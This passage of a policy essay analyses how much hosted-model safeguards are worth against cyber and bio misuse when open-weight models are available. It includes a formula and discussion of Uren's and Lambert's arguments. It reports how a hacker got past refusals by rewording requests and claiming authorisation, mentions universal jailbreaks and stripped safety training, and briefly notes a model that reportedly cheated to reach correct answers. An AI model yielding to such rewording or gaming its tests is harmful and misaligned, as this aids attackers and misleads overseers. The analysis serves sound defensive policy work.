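### Would Beijing limit open releases?

China could do more than the United States to reduce the supply of substitutes, because its companies make the strongest open-weight models. Uren reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Bresnick also saw early signs that officials were debating whether to keep foreigners from using the most advanced models. It was unclear whether the export controls China drafted in October would apply to published weights.

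Beijing has reasons both to allow open-weight releases and to restrict them. Open releases have won Chinese companies users abroad, and the government presents AI as a public good for all countries. But Uren doubts that Beijing will long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards, since people could use them to cause chaos in China too. The Zhuhai operator's agent had already attacked Chinese systems. No restriction had stopped the major releases by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

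A ban would affect only new releases, so its effect would grow as closed models improved. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese releases stopped, Kimi's lag would reach 177 days after about 12 weeks. If American open-weight models stayed about six months behind the frontier, they would then become the most capable open-weight models. On these assumptions, the ban would roughly double the lag between open-weight models and the frontier, from three months to six. The lag would grow further only if American developers also slowed down or stopped publishing weights.

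The ban's effect on misuse would also depend on whether it covered hosted services, which most of the attackers whose access is known were using. If Beijing stopped only the publication of weights, DeepSeek and Alibaba could still sell foreigners access to newer models. If it also blocked foreign customers, many attackers outside China would lose the services they now use, though some could get around the block with resellers and false accounts, as they already do with American models.

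## How much are hosted safeguards still worth when an open alternative exists?

Safeguards on hosted models are worth little against phishing and routine malware. They are worth more where the newest closed models can do something that open-weight models can't, but each lead lasts only a few months. There is too little evidence to put numbers on these values, but a simple formula still helps by separating questions that people tend to confuse.

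### The value of one refusal

Suppose a hosted model refuses to help one misuser. Let q_H be the person's chance of success with the hosted model's full help, q_O the chance with an open-weight model, and q_0 the chance with no AI at all. Let s be the chance that the person switches to the open-weight model after the refusal. The refusal then lowers the chance of success by

V = q_H − [s·q_O + (1 − s)·q_0].

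The bracketed term is the person's chance of success after being refused. The substitution argument is the special case in which everyone switches (s = 1) and the open-weight model is just as useful (q_O = q_H), so V is zero.

The numbers below are invented. They assume a 10% chance of success with the hosted model and 2% without AI.

| Chance of switching (s) | Chance with the open model (q_O) | Chance after the refusal | Value of the refusal (V) |
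|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the chance of success with the open-weight model doubles, but the refusal loses only a fifth of its value. Half of the blocked people never use the open-weight model, so its improvement makes no difference to them.

The formula can also be written as

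V = (q_H − q_0) − s·(q_O − q_0).

The first term is everything the hosted model adds, and the second is how much of that the misuser can expect to recover by switching to an open model. A safeguard can therefore never prevent more than q_H − q_0. If AI barely helps with a crime, refusing to help prevents little of it, whether or not open-weight models exist.

The formula describes one person, so applying it to a whole population's averages can overstate the value. Suppose half of the blocked misusers are skilled, always switch, and have a q_O of 0.10. The other half never switch, and their q_O would be 0.02 if they did. The averages, s = 0.5 and q_O = 0.06, give a value of 0.06. But the refusal is worth nothing against the skilled half and 0.08 against the rest, so the true average is 0.04.

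Skilled people can also raise q_O for everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI, sorts misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks to groups with a developer's resources. It notes that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

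In principle, V can be negative. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training and adding training of their own. If that raised q_O to 0.12 for someone certain to switch, the refusal would raise that person's chance of success by two percentage points. There is no clear documented case of this.

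### Failed safeguards, severity and honest users

A safeguard prevents nothing if the misuser gets past it. Let h be the chance that it holds against everything the person tries. If N people attempt the misuse, each success does harm D, and the safeguard costs honest users C in total, its net benefit is

N·h·V·D − C.

In another invented example, there are 1,000 misusers, the safeguard holds half the time, each crime does $50,000 of harm, and the safeguard costs honest users $1 million in total. If V is 0.06, the safeguard prevents 30 crimes and $1.5 million of harm, which is more than it costs. If V is 0.04, it prevents 20 crimes and only breaks even. A better open-weight model can therefore make a safeguard cost more than it saves long before V reaches zero.

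The value of h differs greatly between subjects. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS obtained the hacker's working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and stressed that the work was authorised, and then the model helped. For this person h was practically zero, so V hardly mattered.

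Providers can strengthen hosted safeguards after they fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it also notes that a closed developer can fix a jailbroken model. The fix reaches every user at once. How much this helps depends on how quickly the provider finds the jailbreak and how quickly attackers find another.

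### Which tasks still leave something to protect

| Task | Open-weight models compared with closed ones | How well hosted safeguards hold | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and routine code | About equal | Poorly, because the requests look ordinary | Small |
| Multi-step intrusion | Close on weakly defended networks, unproven on well-secured ones | Unevenly | Small for weak targets, possibly large for strong ones |
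| New exploits | Equal at finding flaws, behind the newest closed models at exploiting them | Better on the newest models | Moderate and short-lived |
| Known biological weapons | Probably close | Well | Small for each determined misuser |
| New biological weapons | Unclear since November 2026 | Well | Possibly large, but short-lived |

**Phishing and routine code.** Every term in the formula suggests that safeguards have little value here. Older open-weight models already write good phishing emails, and a hosted model can't easily tell a fraudulent invoice from a real one. The hosted model may not help attackers much anyway. Saxe points out that AI has been able to assist with this kind of deception for years without transforming attackers' operations.

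Hosted safeguards may be worth more against long frauds, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to run such frauds on retrained open-weight models with little human supervision. Until they do, hosted providers have many chances to notice a scam that runs for weeks on one account.

**Multi-step intrusion.** In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that the two best US models completed the simulated attack on The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. For a misuser who always switches and couldn't finish the attack without AI, V would be roughly 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. A safeguard that held would therefore have prevented most successes on this network, even though the open-weight model was available and easy to misuse.

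That gap soon narrowed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by Irregular. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's new networks. By then, OpenAI's newest models could take over a much better protected network, which no open-weight model is known to have done. The remaining value of hosted safeguards therefore lies in hindering attacks on well-secured organisations. An open-weight model is probably good enough to attack poorly secured ones, such as the companies the hacker in Ethiopia broke into.

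These success rates are useful for comparing models, but they aren't probabilities of a successful crime. For example, an attacker who can't get into a network gains nothing from a model that is good at moving around inside it.

The value of a safeguard can vary greatly between stages of the same attack. Z.ai's own figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put GLM-5.3 level with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but well behind both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits. A hosted model's refusal to look for flaws would therefore have stopped almost nobody who was willing to switch to GLM-5.3, while a refusal to build exploits was worth more.

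The size of that gap can't go straight into the formula, because ExploitBench also gives credit for attacks that only partly work.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiments help illustrate q_O in practice. GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox releases, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, even with about $100,000 of computing power. A hosted model's refusal was therefore worth little to Firefox users in September and October, though it could have been worth a good deal to Chrome users if the hosted model could do what GLM-5.3 couldn't.

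For weapons, even a very small V can justify a safeguard because D is so large. Safeguards also hold up better in biology than in hacking. But they seriously hinder honest biologists when a provider blocks almost all biology questions, as Anthropic did on Fable 5.

For known weapons, s is probably close to 1 among people determined enough to spend months on the project, and open-weight models provide much of the same help. For new weapons, the value of hosted safeguards depends on whether any open-weight model matches the newest closed models in biology, and nobody has measured this for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

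### What defenders can do with a few months

If open-weight models match closed models on a given hacking ability after 4 to 7 months, a safeguard on that ability mainly delays misuse. AISI calls this delay preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed models. After the delay, the safeguard still works against people who don't switch to an open-weight model.

The same invented numbers show that the delay can matter more than the refusals. Suppose 100 people a month attempt an attack, the safeguard blocks half of them, and half of those blocked switch to an open-weight model. Once that model has caught up with the hosted one, q_H and q_O are both 0.10, and about 8 attacks a month succeed, compared with 10 without the safeguard.

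If defenders used the delay to fix enough flaws to lower both q_H and q_O to 0.06, the attackers would succeed only 5 times a month. The fixes would prevent more successes than the safeguard (3 a month versus 2) because they also protect against people the safeguard never blocked.

The main example of such preparation is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that its members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to a similar model. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix, and the software's maintainers struggled to keep up.

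A fix can also help attackers. Once the changed code is public, they can work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* looked at 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median gap of 19 days before release. That is fast compared with businesses, which typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their systems. But GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each Firefox attack, and its fastest took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and move them from test versions to ordinary users more quickly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow.

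A delay of 4 to 7 months is long compared with a 19-day patch gap. In that time, a browser maker could find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix several times over, while a hospital or factory with old equipment might not manage it once. The delay can therefore be worth a lot for some software and almost nothing for other systems.

Much of the useful work doesn't involve new flaws. Saxe's list of what lets attackers into most networks includes login pages left open to the internet, accounts without a second login step, and old software with known flaws. Defenders can fix these without a frontier model. Doing so lowers q_0 as well as q_H and q_O, but it depends more on staff and budgets than on which company releases which model.

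Developers of open-weight models can also add a short delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. According to Z.ai and Concordia AI, vetted security partners had access first. Two weeks is shorter than the median time between a Firefox fix and its release, so the delay alone couldn't have helped defenders much.

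### Why the value renews, and when it would stop

Each stronger closed model starts a new delay before open-weight models catch up. If that lag stays at five months, hosted safeguards will always restrict access to the abilities that closed models gained in the last five months. In April 2026, they restricted the ability to build complete exploits. By December, open-weight models could do that, and the safeguards restricted the ability to break into well-secured networks.

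How much value hosted safeguards retain depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the lag shrank to one month, safeguards would protect only one month of progress, and few defenders could prepare in that time. If closed models stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up, and safeguards would restrict only the people who didn't switch to them. Faster progress in closed models wouldn't solve the problem either, because defenders would face more new dangers for each month of lag.

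Defenders could also fall behind even if the lag stayed the same. If they needed eight months to deal with a new model's capabilities and open-weight models matched them in five, defenders would be exposed for three months each time. With a new model every few months, these periods could overlap, leaving some important systems always exposed.

### Uren's case that restriction is moot

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, published the best-known version of the argument on 26 June 2026, when US export restrictions had taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. He described the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle".

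Uren's argument has three parts. First, open-weight models follow closed ones quickly. Kimi K2.5 came out in late January 2026 and did well on structured hacking tasks compared with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at most about two months old. Second, ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, so the hacker in Ethiopia could have used Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. Third, no model can reliably tell a criminal from an authorised tester by reading the request, so stricter guardrails wouldn't help much. Uren concluded that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into improving security, to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

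This is persuasive for ordinary hacking, but the case study supports it in an unexpected way. The hacker never switched to an open-weight model, and didn't need to, because the hosted models' safeguards failed. That failure is evidence that h is low, not that s or q_O is high. A provider could respond by improving its safeguards, but it could do nothing about a good open-weight substitute.

The argument is weaker for the models in its title. Uren acknowledged that Kimi K2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and that attackers couldn't simply ask open-weight models to run whole campaigns by themselves. Those abilities made Mythos worth restricting. In June, a blocked attacker who wanted a new browser exploit had no open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview.

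Two months later GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, so Uren was right about the trend. But a restriction that is certain to fail eventually may still be useful until then. Uren accepts this reasoning in the same newsletter when discussing police operations against criminal networks. Several of the networks returned within three to six months, about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models. Uren still considers the operations worth repeating, because criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding and trusted each other less.

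The comparison with police takedowns applies to hosted accounts, because providers can keep closing them just as police can take down a criminal service again when it returns. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

Uren's argument about the export restrictions is stronger. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they covered only foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time and so had to cut off everyone. The restrictions stopped misuse of the models, but defenders also lost access during the months when they could have used them to prepare. In the formula's terms, the restrictions raised h to 1 but placed an enormous burden on honest users. A classifier that blocks a small share of requests is much more likely to prevent enough misuse to justify the burden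 it places on them.

### Lambert's case that the gap can change

Nathan Lambert's arguments are sometimes useful as a reply to Uren, but they predate Uren's and were aimed at other people. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticised people who wanted to restrict open-weight models because they expected one to match Mythos soon. Lambert thought these people were wrong to assume that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same, and expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability.

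Lambert also argued that published weights aren't enough to reproduce a deployed system. An attacker also needs enough computing power to run the model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. If this is right, q_O is much lower for most people than tests of the best open-weight models suggest, and hosted safeguards keep more of their value.

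The prediction about the gap did not come true in 2026. By July, Lambert put it at 3 to 5 months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, down from the 6 to 9 months people had been debating. Barry's later estimate for hacking was longer, but neither figure shows open-weight models falling far behind. Lambert had been more cautious about hacking than about general ability because developers can use public code to train models for hacking.

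The point about harnesses is right, but it should reassure defenders only a little. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, and that a good harness closed most of the gap. Anyone can copy a harness once it is published. The Firefox experiments followed the same pattern. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on them in total, including building a realistic test environment, but each successful attack then cost about $1,000.

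The cost of computing power matters mainly to people who insist on running their own copy of a model. Two days on the cluster Lambert imagines would cost $20,000, but Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies that charge by usage, and none of them refused or flagged its requests. Most documented attackers whose means of access is known also used someone else's servers. The cost barrier Lambert describes would be much more effective if those hosts monitored their customers.

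At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had caused alarm in April. More than a month after its weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert had concluded a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by this but was nervous about it.

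If Lambert is right, the safeguards on Mythos prevented less harm than Anthropic feared. But the events of September don't show what would have happened in April, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had had more than four months to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. The quiet could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation worked. One month is also a short time to discover attacks that their victims may not have noticed.

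In July, Lambert described it as an "incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to be available in a controlled way several months before similar open-weight ones, and called the gap a "natural buffer". The buffer is valuable only if people use it to prepare. Lambert worried that strict regulation of open-weight models would lull governments into thinking they no longer needed to prepare, when it would only slightly delay the same abilities.

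### Monitoring and bans when refusals fail

Saxe wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response instead of tight restrictions. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power, so Saxe expects defenders to gain more from wide access.

Monitoring can help even when the model complies. Suppose the provider has a chance m of noticing a misuser who gets past the refusals and closing the account before the harm is done. That person then has the same alternatives as someone the model refused at the start, so h in the formula becomes h + (1 − h)·m. If refusals hold 20% of the time and monitoring catches 30% of the rest, the combined figure is 44%, more than double the figure for refusals alone.

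The value of m must be lower if people can easily open new accounts, and a ban after the theft can prevent only later ones. A banned person may also move to an open-weight model. OpenAI disabled an account that apparently belonged to the operator in Zhuhai, who is also known to have used DeepSeek. Monitoring still has an advantage in cases like the one in Ethiopia. Each of the hacker's requests could have come from an honest tester, but an account used to attack 14 companies gives a reviewer much more evidence.

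Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch and block them there. The record doesn't support this very well, since many attackers kept using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. This strengthens the case for monitoring, because providers can monitor only the attackers who keep using their models.

Monitoring also produces information that a refusal alone doesn't. A provider can warn victims, give evidence to the police and learn which methods attackers are trying. Nobody can directly observe how people misuse downloaded models, so Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest using abuse of hosted models as an indirect sign. This sign would become less reliable if the two groups of misusers became less alike.

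Open-weight models give providers a reason not to refuse every request that looks suspicious. When an open-weight model is as good as the hosted one at a task, a refusal prevents little harm and may send the person to a model nobody monitors. Allowing the request and reviewing the account could then prevent more harm, and would burden honest users less. But if only the newest closed model can do the task, allowing the request gives a misuser help they can't get elsewhere, and they keep any working exploit even if the provider later bans them.
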